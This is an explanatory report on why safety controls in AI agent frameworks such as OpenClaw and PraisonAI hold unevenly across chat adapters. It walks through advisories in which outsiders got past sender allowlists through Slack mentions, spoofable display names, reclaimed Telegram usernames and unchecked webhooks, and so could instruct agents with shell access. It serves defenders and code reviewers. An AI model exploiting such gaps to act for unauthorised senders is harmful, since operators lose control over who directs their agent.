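# Uneven safety guarantees across integration adapters in agent frameworks

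## Agent frameworks, adapters and safety controls

PraisonAI is an open-source framework for building AI agents. Before version 4.6.59, an operator could list the Slack users allowed to instruct the agent, and the software dropped ordinary messages from everyone else. But it let through messages from excluded users if they were sent as mentions of the agent, according to GitLab's security advisory *GHSA-qvpf-j64c-jmhr* (2026).

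An agent framework is software that runs a language model in a loop and connects it to users, model services and tools. A language model by itself only generates text, so the framework passes it a user's request, carries out any action specified in the model's output, returns the result, and repeats until the model produces a final answer. Whoever installs and configures the framework is its operator. An operator can connect one agent to Slack, Telegram and SMS at the same time and give it access to a command line, a browser and the company's files, so it matters a lot who is allowed to instruct it.

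An adapter, also called a connector, channel, plugin or integration, is the code that connects a framework to one outside platform, model service or tool. A chat adapter carries messages between the agent and a messaging platform. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, the Telegram and Discord adapters run on the user's machine and repeatedly check the platform for new messages, while others wait for a webhook, a request that an outside system sends when something happens there. A model interface converts the framework's requests into the format that one model provider accepts, and converts the replies back. A tool connection links the agent to something it can act on, such as a shell or a database. Sibling adapters are adapters of the same framework that fill the same role for different platforms, such as its Slack and Telegram adapters.

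An adapter usually receives several kinds of event. On Slack, mentions and ordinary messages are separate event types, and many platforms also have slash commands and buttons. Each kind of event that carries input to the agent is an entry point.

### OpenClaw

Most of the public evidence about adapters and their faults comes from OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people talk to through the chat apps they already use. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025, and it took its present name in late January 2026. OpenClaw's *Chat channels* lists 33 of these apps, from WhatsApp and Slack to IRC, Nostr and SMS, so developers have had to solve the same problem many times. Because the code is open, anyone can compare their solutions and read the fixes.

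OpenClaw also has a large security record. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classifies 470 advisories filed by mid-April 2026. The number is partly a result of the attention the project received. It passed 200,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub within weeks of its January relaunch, and it drew security researchers before it had a mature process for handling their reports. A framework with ten advisories may have had fewer people examining its code. OpenClaw's record is therefore useful for studying how these faults arise, but it is a poor guide to how common they are in other frameworks.

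### One request, from chat message to tool action

When someone on Telegram asks an OpenClaw agent to delete old log files from a computer, the Telegram adapter receives the message first. In the architecture that Suwansathit and colleagues describe, the adapter checks the sender against the channel's list of permitted senders, identifies the conversation the message belongs to, and passes the message to the gateway, the central broker between OpenClaw's components. The gateway queues messages so that two requests in the same conversation do not run at once.

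The next component is the agent runtime, which contains the loop. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, the runtime takes in the message, assembles the context, calls the model, runs tools, streams the reply and saves the session, in that order. To assemble the context, it combines the new message with earlier conversation, standing instruction files and any loaded "skills", which are packages of instructions that often come from third parties.

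The second adapter, the model interface, sends the assembled context to whichever provider the operator has configured. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* describes the response as either text for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a particular tool with particular parameters. Because the interface is the same for every provider, an operator can replace Claude with GPT or a locally hosted model without changing the runtime.

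A request to delete files is a tool call, which uses the third adapter. The runtime handles simple tools itself, such as reading a file or fetching a web page, but it forwards shell commands through the gateway to a privileged process on the user's machine. That process checks the command against a list of permitted commands, checks whether a person has approved it, and runs it. The output goes back to the model, which may call another tool or write a final reply. The Telegram adapter sends that reply to the user.

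Frameworks spread their safety controls over several points along this path because different information is available at each. The sender's account is known at the Telegram adapter, before the model has chosen a command. By the time the command reaches the tool connection, the sender's identity is available only if every earlier component passed it along.

### Four recurring controls

A safety control is a mechanism meant to restrict or supervise the agent. The most common is the allowlist, which permits only the senders, groups or commands listed in it. OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* defines four policies for direct messages. Under the default policy, "pairing", an unknown sender receives a code that expires after an hour, and the agent ignores the sender until the operator approves the code. The "allowlist" policy blocks unknown senders without offering a code. The "open" policy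 admits anyone, but only if the operator has also put a wildcard in the allowlist. The "disabled" policy ignores all direct messages. An allowlist of people needs a stable identifier for each person, meaning an account identifier that the platform assigns and the holder cannot change.

An approval gate holds an action until a person accepts or rejects it. When Claude Code reaches a permission prompt, the session stops until the user answers. Anthropic notes that a user away from the keyboard can answer from a chat app only if the app's adapter declares that it can relay such prompts. The gate therefore depends partly on the chat adapter, even though a tool carries out the action.

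A content filter examines the text that goes into or comes out of a model, and blocks or alters whatever breaks a rule, such as a reply that contains a password. To do so, it has to receive all of the text from every model interface in a form it can read.

Anyone who discovers a webhook's address can send requests to it, so the platform attaches a request signature, which is a code computed from the request and a secret shared with the operator. The adapter repeats the computation and refuses the request if the codes differ. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authenticating as verifying who is making a request and authorizing as granting that party access. The signature authenticates the request, and the allowlist authorizes the sender. The allowlist gives little protection without the signature, because a forged request can carry any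 sender's identifier.

Each of these controls also needs a rule for when its check cannot finish, for example because a field is missing or a server does not respond. A control fails open if it then permits the action and fails closed if it refuses. OpenClaw's access groups are named lists of senders that an operator defines once and uses on several channels. They fail closed, so an allowlist entry that refers to a nonexistent group authorizes nobody.

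### What an operator assumes

Operators configure these controls through settings that have the same name across adapters. According to OpenClaw's documentation, every channel that can receive direct messages supports the dmPolicy setting, which screens those messages before any processing. An operator who sets it to "allowlist" will reasonably conclude that strangers cannot instruct the agent by direct message, regardless of the app or the kind of event it sends. Many will also conclude that nothing a stranger writes can reach the model.

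OpenClaw's filtering of group-chat text varies by platform, as its developers acknowledge. OpenClaw's *Groups* opens by stating that the software treats group chats "consistently across surfaces" and names nine platforms, but it also distinguishes between who may trigger the agent and what surrounding text the model then receives. Allowlists mainly control who may trigger the agent. When a permitted member replies to a stranger's message, the quoted text may be sent to the model with the reply. Some channels filter this text by sender in certain cases, while others pass it on as received, and the page tells readers to "expect differences by surface". Later documentation describes a setting that restricts such text to permitted senders, but the default still lets everything through.

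The single name also covers much separate code. OpenClaw's *Building channel plugins* makes each channel's plugin responsible for its own direct-message policy and allowlists, while the core supplies one shared tool for sending messages. Claude Code has a similar division, with a sender allowlist in every approved channel plugin. Even access groups, which are meant to save operators from repeating themselves, work only on channels whose developers have connected them to OpenClaw's shared authorization code. *Access groups* lists 19 such channels.

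### Uneven guarantees

Let A be the set of adapters in a framework, and let E(a) be the set of entry points that adapter a handles. Write C(a, e) for the statement that control C acts as documented on input that arrives at adapter a through entry point e. Then:

C holds for the framework only if C(a, e) is true for every a in A and every e in E(a).

A safety guarantee is uneven when the documentation states it for the whole framework but it holds for only some pairs of adapter and event type. In PraisonAI, the guarantee held for Slack messages but failed for Slack mentions. The definition extends to model interfaces and tool connections, because a model's reply and a tool's output are also events that bring input into the agent's loop.

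If a control fails on one pair of adapter and entry point, it doesn't protect against anyone who can reach that pair, so averages are misleading. A framework with fifteen adapters and four entry points on each has sixty pairs. A control that works on fifty-nine of them scores 98 percent but doesn't stop someone who can use the sixtieth. If each pair had an independent 1 percent chance of a fault, the chance that all sixty were sound would be only about 55 percent. Real faults are not independent, since developers copy each other's code and repeat each other's mistakes, so this figure only illustrates how quickly it becomes harder to keep every pair sound as the number of pairs grows.

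Who can exploit a fault matters as much as how many faults there are. To exploit the PraisonAI fault, a person had to belong to the Slack workspace and be able to mention the agent in a channel where the operator had installed it. Nobody could exploit it if the operator had connected the agent only to Telegram. Each new adapter adds control-adapter pairs, so installing a plugin can break a guarantee that previously held, even if the control and its settings stay the same.

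The requirement that every pair pass is old. Saltzer and Schroeder called it complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They applied the rule to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. They noted that it requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, which for a chat agent means a stable identifier and a valid signature. They also distrusted any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. Nobody has refuted the principle, but its adoption has been limited. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, counted it among those that have "failed to thrive", while least privilege, the rule that a program should have no more access than its job requires, became a staple.

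Part of the difficulty is that adapters are meant to let developers work with one common idea of "a message from a sender" and ignore how Slack differs from Nostr. The programmer Joel Spolsky wrote in *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (Joel on Software, 2002) that "[a]ll non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." An abstraction leaks when its users still feel the differences it was meant to hide. Spolsky's main example is TCP, the internet protocol designed to provide reliable delivery over an unreliable network. TCP checks whether data has arrived and resends what is lost, but it can't deliver anything if the cable is cut.

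Most of the leaks in the essay waste time or cause confusion, but one is closer to a failed control. Some systems keep users' home directories on a remote server and let programs treat the files as local. A user may keep a file there with an instruction to forward all mail to another address. If the server is down when mail arrives, the mail program does not find the file and does not forward the mail. The interface gives the same result whether the instruction does not exist or is temporarily out of reach. An adapter makes the same mistake, with worse results, when it treats a missing sender field as "no restriction applies".

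### Silent failure and documented limits

A control fails silently when it does not act and produces no error, warning or log entry about the failure. Access controls are especially prone to this because, as Saltzer and Schroeder observed, normal use does not usually include attempts at improper access, so nobody notices an unwanted access path. For example, if an allowlist wrongly blocks the operator's colleague, the colleague will soon complain, but if it wrongly admits a stranger, the agent responds as usual and everything appears to work.

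Other gaps in support are documented, as in one OpenClaw example that involves a convenience feature rather than a safety control. On Discord, LINE, Matrix, Slack and Telegram, the agent can introduce itself when it joins a group, and the operator can switch this off. All other channels reject the option "rather than accepting a setting they never read", according to OpenClaw's channel list. The operator therefore learns of the gap while writing the configuration, before relying on the option.

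Some limits appear only in the manual. OpenClaw says the rule that the agent should answer in groups only when someone mentions it applies only where the software can detect mentions. A group's owner can turn that rule on or off with a command on WhatsApp, but the other channels ignore the command. An operator who has read the manual will know this, but a group owner on another platform who hasn't read it and types the command to quiet the agent is in much the same position as someone affected by a silent failure.

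## How safety checks come to be written once per adapter

When an operator sets dmPolicy to "allowlist" on fifteen OpenClaw channels, much of the code that carries out the setting differs from channel to channel. The division between shared and channel-specific code changed during 2026. In April, when Suwansathit and colleagues completed their study of OpenClaw's advisories, part of the allowlist check was in shared code and the rest was written separately for each channel.

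### Inside a channel adapter

Before a message reaches the agent, the adapter receives an event from the platform, verifies that the platform sent it, identifies the sender, checks the allowlist, computes a session key and hands the message to the gateway.

Each adapter had its own code for receiving events, because platforms deliver them in different ways and formats. OpenClaw's plugin developer guide from that spring states that each channel plugin "owns its own inbound pipeline". The pipeline turns the platform's event into the fields OpenClaw uses, such as the text, the sender and whether the conversation is a group.

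The adapter was also responsible for verifying a request's origin. The guide's webhook example includes the comment "verify signatures yourself", but the code below it reads the request and passes it on with no visible verification step. A developer who copies the example and misses the comment could easily publish an adapter that works normally but accepts forged requests. A later version of OpenClaw's guide, which refers to releases from September 2026, still has the same example.

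An event usually describes its sender in several fields, such as a numeric account ID, a username and a display name. Each adapter's developer chose which field to compare with the allowlist, and in 13 advisories the developer had chosen one that users can change.

The allowlist step was partly shared between adapters. In the OpenClaw (2026) source code as of 18 April, a common function takes the operator's policy and lists and returns a decision to allow, block or start pairing. The shared code handles missing or invalid data safely. It defaults to pairing if the direct-message policy is missing, and to the allowlist if the group policy is missing or unrecognised. If it can't read the stored pairing approvals, it treats them as empty.

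To check whether a sender matches the list, the common function calls a second function, isSenderAllowed, which each adapter supplies. Each adapter therefore defines what counts as a match, while the shared code handles the result. The adapter also indicates whether the message came from a group, and so which list applies.

Adapters differed in how much of the shared code they used. In OpenClaw (2026), the Telegram adapter imported shared helpers for comparing sender IDs and merging lists, but handled invalid allowlist entries itself. The Nextcloud Talk adapter once had its own version of the group rules, including what to do when the list was empty. By March 2026, a commit titled *refactor* had moved those rules into shared code, but the adapter still compared senders itself.

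The gateway uses a session key to identify which conversation a message belongs to, and so which earlier messages the model will see with it. OpenClaw's core set the key's overall format, while each adapter parsed its platform's conversation identifiers, some of which include a thread or topic. An adapter that parses an identifier incorrectly can attach one group's history to another group's message. Histories can also mix because of configuration, since OpenClaw puts all direct messages into one session by default. It recommends separate sessions if more than one person can write to the agent.

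In the last step, the core passed the message to the agent, relying on everything the adapter had reported about the message's origin, sender and conversation.

### The advisory study

A security advisory is a published notice of a vulnerability that lists the affected and repaired versions. The 470 advisories in the study came out in three waves between 31 January and 15 April 2026. A coordinated audit produced the first 73 by 16 February, another 150 appeared by the end of February, and the remaining 247 arrived in March and April.

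Suwansathit and colleagues sorted the advisories by the part of OpenClaw where the fault lay. The channel input, where adapters receive and check messages, accounts for 119 advisories (25.3 percent) across 15 adapters. Only the gateway has more, with 121. The component that checks shell commands is third, with 77.

The paper's close reading covers only 35 of the 119 channel-input advisories. Of those 35, 13 concern ways around an allowlist, 10 concern webhook authentication, and 12 concern adapters that leaked credentials or passed unsafe content to the agent. The paper also reports a February snapshot of 190 advisories, 35 of them in the channel input, so the close reading seems to predate most of the corpus. The paper gives no such breakdown for the other 84. The same proportions can't be assumed to hold for all 119, especially because the early reports came largely from people who were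 auditing the code together and may have been looking for the same things.

### What advisory counts can show

An advisory is good evidence that a particular fault existed in particular versions, and a set of advisories can show the same fault in several adapters. The number of advisories is much weaker evidence of how many faults a program has or which part of it is worst.

Advisory counts depend heavily on how hard people look. The second wave had twice as many reports as the first in fewer days, and the code can't have become that much worse in two weeks. A few people can also raise the total. OpenClaw's release notes for version 2026.2.26 credit one person with reporting at least seven of the security faults it fixes. If that person had spent February on another project, OpenClaw would have had fewer advisories for the same code.

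A company selling a closed product can fix faults without telling anyone, so a short list of advisories may reflect a policy of not publishing them rather than good code.

One mistake can also produce several advisories. In OpenClaw, pairing is supposed to admit a person to direct messages only. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-26328* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, the iMessage adapter also let pairing approvals satisfy the group allowlist until version 2026.2.14. OSV's *CVE-2026-31991* (2026) records the same fault in the Signal adapter until version 2026.2.26, and GitLab's *GHSA-25pw-4h6w-qwvm* (2026) records it in the adapter for BlueBubbles, another route into iMessage. GitLab's *GHSA-jv6r-27ww-4gw4* (2026) describes the fault in general terms and shares one of its fixes with the Signal entry.

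These four advisories probably describe the same mistake, but its repetition matters here because it left the adapters with uneven guarantees. OpenClaw's developers corrected the rule for iMessage, but Signal users did not get the correction until a later release. By April, the shared policy code contained the rule, with a comment that pairing approvals are for direct messages only, so every adapter that called this code got the corrected version.

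The advisories also vary in severity. OpenClaw assessed the BlueBubbles fault as a "constrained authorization-consistency issue" that did not give anyone control of the host computer. Some advisories are duplicates. GitLab's *GHSA-7hrg-5w46-5r2x* (2026), published shortly after the study's cutoff, is a withdrawn duplicate of another advisory about Slack threads.

### Why the code was separate

Suwansathit and colleagues argue that the same error keeps coming back because of OpenClaw's architecture "rather than any particular developer oversight". In their account, developers built each adapter to suit its own platform, and OpenClaw gave them no shared identity check, webhook verification library or policy on sending credentials. They mainly recommend a shared security interface that every new adapter would have to use.

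The repeated faults fit this explanation well, but "no shared identity check" overstates the gap. The paper describes adapters checking senders through a common allowlist file, and the April code shares still more. OpenClaw had no shared rule about which field identifies a person, and a common allowlist routine is of little use if an adapter gives it the wrong field.

The paper also treats the Nextcloud Talk and Telegram adapters as independent codebases whose developers happened to make the same error, but the code it prints suggests that they were less independent. The faulty functions in both adapters share the same three field names in their results and two of their three labels for how a match came about. Both developers may have used a common result format, but someone may also have adapted one function from the other, or both from an earlier adapter. In that case, copying spread the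 error, and one bad example in the repository could account for several advisories.

OpenClaw was less than six months old when the study ended, and its growth probably made copying adapters more attractive. The quickest way to support a new chat app is to copy a working adapter and replace the calls to the platform, but this also copies any mistakes the first developer made.

Outside contributors are another plausible cause, because a person who uses only LINE has little reason to read the Signal adapter. More than twenty of the fixes in OpenClaw's 2026.2.26 release came from contributors' proposed changes, including one to an authorization check in the LINE adapter alone, though this doesn't establish who wrote the faulty code. According to the release notes, the maintainers also made adapters more consistent by correcting how allowlists inherit settings on eight channels at once and moving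 one group of helpers into common code "to remove channel/plugin drift".

However good the shared library is, some checks have to be written separately for each adapter because platforms offer different proof of who sent a message. OpenClaw's *Channel ingress API* describes several of these differences. Discord supplies the author's account ID over a connection that the bot has authenticated. Google Chat signs a token that the adapter can check. An IRC server confirms which connection a message came from, but OpenClaw's general IRC adapter has no proof of who owns the account.

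Missing shared code is still the best explanation for the repeated faults. But the study has no comparison with a framework of similar size that shared its checks from the start, so it can't show how many faults this would have prevented.

### Counting the places to be right

A simple calculation shows why repetition is risky even for careful developers. Suppose a framework has 15 adapters, each with 6 entry points, and every entry point needs 4 checks. If developers write each check separately, there are 15 × 6 × 4 = 360 places to be right. Suppose also that they get each place right 99 percent of the time, and that a mistake in one place makes a mistake elsewhere neither more nor less likely. Then:

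P(all 360 right) = 0.99^360 ≈ 2.7 percent.

Now suppose they write the 4 checks once, and each of the 90 entry points makes a single call that runs all of them. There are 4 + 90 = 94 places to be right:

P(all 94 right) = 0.99^94 ≈ 39 percent.

The improvement depends on each entry point running all 4 checks through a single call. If every entry point had to call the checks separately, the code would have to be right in 364 places, and the probability that all of them are right would fall to about 2.6 percent, slightly worse than with no sharing. If all 6 entry points of an adapter went through one common call, there would be only 19 places and the probability would be about 83 percent. Calls are also easier to write than checks. If each of 90 calls is right 99.9 percent of the time, the probability is about 88 percent.

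In practice, copied code makes faults cluster, so a framework is more likely to have none, but one that has a fault is more likely to have many. The 360 separate checks contain 3.6 faults on average, whether or not the faults are independent.

Sharing also has a drawback, because a mistake in a shared check affects all 90 entry points. On the figures above, sharing lowers the average number of coding mistakes from 3.6 to 0.94, but it raises the average number of places where a check fails from 3.6 to about 7.2, because each place now depends on both the check and the call. Sharing is still usually the better choice, because an attacker needs only one gap and so the chance of having no gaps matters most. Reviewers can also study 4 checks far more closely than 360, and a single repair reaches every adapter that uses the code.

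### Why the calls remain a weakness

A shared check protects only the paths that call it. According to GitLab, OpenClaw had a check for direct messages on Discord but did not consistently apply it to reactions in versions up to 2026.2.24.

An adapter can also call the shared function but pass it a wrong result. In OpenClaw's April code, the shared function itself checks for an empty allowlist on group messages and blocks the message if it finds one. For direct messages, it relies on the adapter's isSenderAllowed function, so an adapter that treated an empty list as "no restriction" would admit everyone, even though the shared code was correct. OSV's *CVE-2026-22170* records a fault with this effect in the BlueBubbles adapter before version 2026.2.22.

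Tests of the shared code can miss such errors. The *refactor* commit adds tests that run for each channel name in a list, but they replace isSenderAllowed with a stub that always rejects the sender. As a result, they test the shared function repeatedly and never run any adapter's own comparison.

OpenClaw has since moved more of the work into its core. With the newer access check in its *Channel ingress API*, which is still experimental, an adapter passes in the operator's original allowlists and facts about the sender, and the core works out which entries apply. OpenClaw's published code from June 2026 marks an older helper as deprecated in favour of this check. OpenClaw also offers a single function that handles a platform event from receipt to dispatch, so developers have fewer calls to remember.

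The adapter still has to use the new check on every path and describe each event correctly, because only the adapter receives what the platform delivers. One event mode skips shared authorization. OpenClaw provides this mode for events that a plugin generates internally, but an adapter that used it for something a stranger sent would bypass the check.

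## Sender allowlists and names that users can change

An operator who adds "alice" to an allowlist means one person, but an adapter that checks the list against a name users can change may admit someone else. OpenClaw's developers fixed this flaw in one adapter after another between February and May 2026.

### Which names identify an account

Telegram gives each account a permanent numeric ID. The holder can also register a username such as @alice and later give it up, after which someone else can take it. Nextcloud Talk, the chat service of the self-hosted office suite Nextcloud, sends each message with an actor.id, which never changes, and an actor.name, a display name that the user can edit. Slack and Discord also give each account a permanent user ID alongside names that the user chooses.

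Matrix is harder because it is a network of independently run servers. A full Matrix ID, such as @alice:example.org, consists of a local part ("alice") and the name of the server that hosts the account. According to OSV's *GHSA-rmxw-jxxx-4cpc*, the local part alone doesn't identify a user, because another server can have its own "alice". An allowlist entry therefore has to be both permanent and unique among everyone who can reach the agent.

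The table below lists the identifier that belongs in an allowlist on each platform. The last six rows follow *fix(security): make allowFrom id-only by default with dangerous name opt-in* (#24907), a February 2026 change to OpenClaw's code and documentation.

| Platform | Stable identifier | Unreliable names |
|---|---|---|
| Telegram | Numeric user ID | Username |
| Nextcloud Talk | actor.id | actor.name |
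| Matrix | Full ID, including the server | Display name, local part alone |
| Slack | User ID | Username, display name |
| Discord | Numeric user ID | Username, display name, tag |
| Google Chat | User ID | Email address |
| Microsoft Teams | Directory object ID | Display name, sign-in name |
| Mattermost | 26-character user ID | Username |
| IRC | Nickname with user and host | Nickname alone |

The IRC entry is harder to imitate than a bare nickname, but it is weaker than the others because it doesn't prove who owns the account.

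### The Nextcloud Talk and Telegram functions

Before it was fixed, the Nextcloud Talk adapter checked senders with a function that took the allowlist, the sender's ID and, optionally, the sender's display name. In the code that Suwansathit and colleagues reproduce, the function first looks for the ID in the allowlist. If the ID isn't there, it looks for the display name, and it admits the sender if either matches.

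This put operators at risk even if they had listed only IDs. A Nextcloud ID can be an ordinary word such as "alice", and the function checked both IDs and display names against the same list, so one person's display name could match another person's ID. GitLab's *Nextcloud Talk allowlist bypass via actor.name display name spoofing* describes this case. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in OpenClaw* reports the same fault in the adapter for Feishu, a workplace chat app. It also reports a related fault in the rules that decide which tools each sender may use. One sender's identifier could collide with another's if the operator had not marked what kind of identifier a rule referred to.

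The Nextcloud fix only removed code. OpenClaw's developers deleted the display-name input and the second lookup, and edited the three places that had supplied the name. They also removed "name" from the function's possible results, so the type checker rejects any remaining code that relies on it.

The Telegram function also checked usernames. It admitted everyone if the list contained a wildcard, then looked for the sender's numeric ID, and finally compared the username with each entry, ignoring case and the @ sign, so an entry of "alice" matched @ALICE. The fix removed the username comparison, and since version 2026.2.14 the adapter has accepted only numeric IDs, according to OSV's *GHSA-mj5r-hh7j-4gxf* (2026).

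On Telegram, the risk fell mainly on operators who had listed usernames, since numeric IDs and usernames look nothing alike. If a trusted contact gave up the username @alice, whoever claimed it next got access to the agent. The operator saw no error because the configuration hadn't changed and the new holder's messages passed the check.

### Tests that protected the fault

The Telegram adapter had a passing automated test for username matching. Its title began "allows group messages from senders in allowFrom (by username)", and it checked that the adapter passed one such message to the agent. A developer who removed username matching would have seen the test fail and could reasonably have concluded that the removal was a mistake.

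The fix reversed the existing test. Its title now begins "blocks group messages when allowFrom is configured with @username entries", and the expected number of messages passed on changed from one to zero.

Suwansathit and colleagues report that OpenClaw's tests also confirmed name matching on Nextcloud Talk. Change #24907 reversed a Discord test called "matches ids or names", a Google Chat test that accepted a raw email address, and an IRC test that accepted a bare nickname. It also replaced the names of Discord users in OpenClaw's example configurations with numeric IDs.

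Suwansathit and colleagues generally attribute the fault to developers confusing a display name with a persistent identifier. But the tests and examples suggest that the developers of several adapters chose to accept names and missed the security risk. More of the same tests would not have exposed the problem, because they were based on the same assumption as the code.

### Converting old lists

Removing username matching also locks out legitimate users whose usernames are in an existing allowlist. For Telegram, OpenClaw's developers added a conversion step to the repair command `openclaw doctor --fix`. It looks up each @username in the configuration through Telegram's Bot API and replaces it with the account's numeric ID. The step needs a working bot token and may fail on some entries, so they also made OpenClaw's security audit warn about any non-numeric entries that remain.

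Telegram can only return the account that currently holds a username, a limit the advisory doesn't mention. If the username passed to someone else before the operator ran the conversion command, the tool would write the wrong person's ID into the list, and that person would keep access even after giving up the username. Operators should therefore confirm each converted ID with the person it is supposed to belong to, especially in an old list.

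### The same fault across adapters

The Matrix adapter was fixed first. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-23546* (2026), until version 2026.2.2 it compared direct-message allowlist entries with the sender's display name and with the local part of the sender's ID, ignoring the server. Anyone on another Matrix server could therefore match an entry that used a display name or a bare local part by choosing the same name. In a private Slack workspace, by contrast, a person first needs an account.

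OpenClaw's Discord adapter simplified names before comparing them, for example by turning "Dev__Chat" into "dev-chat", so different users' tags could match the same allowlist entry. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25425* (2026) records the fix in version 2026.2.22. If OpenClaw could find the account behind a listed name, it now preferred that account's ID when checking messages. It left the operator's file unchanged and still accepted names "for compatibility".

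Change #24907, which Steinberger committed in February and which is in version 2026.2.23, went further. It made the Discord, Slack, Google Chat, Microsoft Teams, Mattermost and IRC adapters ignore names when checking a message unless the operator sets `dangerouslyAllowNameMatching`. The matching functions treat a missing value as "no", so a developer who forgets to pass the option along one code path will lock out some users listed by name instead of letting strangers in.

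The change also corrected a shared matching helper that the Teams adapter called, because the helper accepted names as well.

OpenClaw's developers made another round of repairs in May. The OSV records are *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* (2026) for Slack, *CVE-2026-53857* (2026) for the Vietnamese messaging app Zalo, *CVE-2026-53811* (2026) for Matrix, *CVE-2026-53849* (2026) for Discord and *CVE-2026-62224* (2026) for Teams.

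The table lists these cases by the version that fixed them. OpenClaw's version numbers roughly follow the calendar. For example, version 2026.2.22 came out on 23 February (OpenClaw, 2026). The scores use version 4 of CVSS, a standard severity scale from 0 to 10, except where marked.

| Repaired in | Adapter | What could match an entry | Record | Record published | CVSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
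| 2026.2.2 | Matrix | Display name or local part | Positive Technologies, CVE-2026-28471 | 17 February | 6.3 |
| 2026.2.14 | Telegram | Username | OSV, GHSA-mj5r-hh7j-4gxf | 18 February | 6.9 |
| 2026.2.22 | Discord | Simplified name or tag | Positive Technologies, GHSA-4cqv-h74h-93j4 | 3 March | 6.5 (v3.1) |
| 2026.2.23 | Six adapters | Names, now off by default | OpenClaw, change #24907 | February | none |
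| 2026.5.3 | Slack | Display name | OSV, GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86 | 2 July | 8.6 |
| 2026.5.3 | Zalo | Display name | OSV, CVE-2026-53857 | 16 June | 8.6 |
| 2026.5.7 | Matrix | Display name | OSV, CVE-2026-53811 | 11 June | 7.7 |
| 2026.5.7 | Discord | Display name | OSV, CVE-2026-53849 | 16 June | 8.6 |
| 2026.5.12 | Teams | Display name | OSV, CVE-2026-62224 | 17 July | 2.3 |

The table omits Nextcloud Talk, Feishu and other adapters that had the same fault. CertiK's *OpenClaw Security Report* counts more than 60 allowlist bypasses, but changeable names caused only some of them.

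The scores for the May repairs range from 2.3 to 8.6, although the descriptions of the faults are nearly the same. Some of the difference may come from how each platform works or from what the assessors assumed about a typical installation. An operator who installs only high-severity repairs would have fixed Slack but not Teams.

Disclosure also came well after the fixes. VulnCheck's *Privilege Escalation via Mutable Slack Display Names in allowFrom* (2026) dates the first public notice of the Slack fault to 28 May, more than three weeks after the date in the fixed version's number. GitHub's advisory database added an entry on 2 July. Operators who waited for an advisory before upgrading therefore remained exposed longer than those who upgraded routinely.

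The Slack entry is unclear about whether version 2026.5.3-1 contains the repair. It names 2026.5.3 as the first repaired release but lists everything up to 2026.5.3-1 as affected. Under the npm package manager's numbering rules, 2026.5.3-1 comes before 2026.5.3, so the two statements are consistent. But OpenClaw seems to use such suffixes for follow-up releases, in which case 2026.5.3-1 came later and should contain the repair. Installing a version later than both avoids the uncertainty.

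### Why Slack and Discord needed another repair

Slack and Discord still had this fault in May, which is surprising if adapters had ignored names by default since February. Published accounts differ on the cause. According to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53823*, the Slack adapter compared the display name on each incoming message with the allowlist, and the May fix made ID matching the default. According to VPNCentral's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access*, which summarizes an analysis published on InfosecWriteups, the adapters looked up each listed name at startup and trusted the ID of whichever account they found.

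Let L be the operator's list, id(a) the stable identifier of account a, and name(a, t) its name at time t. Let lookup(x, s) be the ID that the adapter finds for entry x when it starts at time s. Then:

Direct matching admits a at time t if id(a) ∈ L or name(a, t) ∈ L.

Startup lookup admits a if id(a) ∈ L or id(a) = lookup(x, s) for some x in L.

ID-only matching admits a only if id(a) ∈ L.

A name change affects access immediately if the adapter matches names directly, but if the adapter looks names up at startup, the change has no effect until it restarts and repeats the lookup. Between restarts, the adapter allows the account it found, even if that account is renamed.

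OpenClaw's February code fits VPNCentral's account better than SecureLayer7's, because change #24907 had already added the ID-only default that SecureLayer7 attributes to the May repair. In the Discord code, the matching function skips names unless the operator has turned on name matching. The Slack documentation describes the same rule, but it also kept an older statement that allowlist entries "are resolved at startup when token access allows". On Discord, the repair for colliding names had made the adapter look up names and prefer the resulting IDs.

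The February change probably stopped adapters from comparing names when a message arrived, but left them converting names to IDs at startup. If the lookup found the wrong account, the later check would compare IDs correctly and still admit the wrong person. Tests of the comparison alone could not catch this, because the list would already contain the wrong ID. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about relying on remembered results applies, since the lookup might be weeks out of date.

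The advisories don't establish which mechanism was involved. The Slack advisory describes an account that "could match a policy entry through mutable display metadata", which fits either mechanism, and OSV's entry doesn't identify the repair commit. The Discord advisory, reproduced in Corgea's *OpenClaw*, has almost the same wording. Startup lookup is therefore an inference from the February code and documentation, supported by VPNCentral's summary. SecureLayer7 may have read about the ID-only default in the current documentation and assumed that the May repair introduced it.

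From February, the `doctor` command warned operators about allowlist entries that looked like names and recommended replacing them with stable IDs. But it recognised names by their form, and its rule for Slack treated any unbroken run of eight or more letters and digits as an ID, so it would have flagged "alice" but missed "jonathan". Its rule for Teams looked for a space or an @ sign, so it missed single-word display names. An operator with such entries could run the check, see no warning and conclude that the list contained only IDs.

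### Turning an advisory into a detector

The May findings came from AgentGG, an open-source tool that uses language models to look for security faults in code. Help Net Security's *AgentGG* describes how it works. Each detector is a text file that states when it applies, which files to examine and what to look for. A model first identifies the project's languages and structure. The relevant detectors then run in parallel, and each follows the code across files to confirm a suspected fault before reporting it. In an optional second pass, a model rereads the code behind each finding and labels it confirmed, false positive, out of scope or uncertain.

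The OpenClaw analysis turned past advisories into detectors. VPNCentral traces the relevant pattern to the Telegram advisory, which had identified the changeable field and the stable ID that should have replaced it. The detector based on that pattern flagged Slack, Discord, Matrix, Zalo and Teams, while the other detectors found nothing. IANS's *OpenClaw Zero-Days Allow Attackers to Hijack Agents Across Messaging Platforms* (2026) credits the findings to Philip Garabandic, the security engineer who leads AgentGG's development, and reports that OpenClaw's maintainers fixed each one by enforcing ID-based matching.

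A text search would probably have missed some of these cases. In the Telegram fault, the code compared a username with a list. If the later faults arose at startup, the code that looked up the name was separate from the code that checked the message, and each could look reasonable by itself. To find such a fault, a reviewer had to follow an entry from the configuration file through the lookup to the final check.

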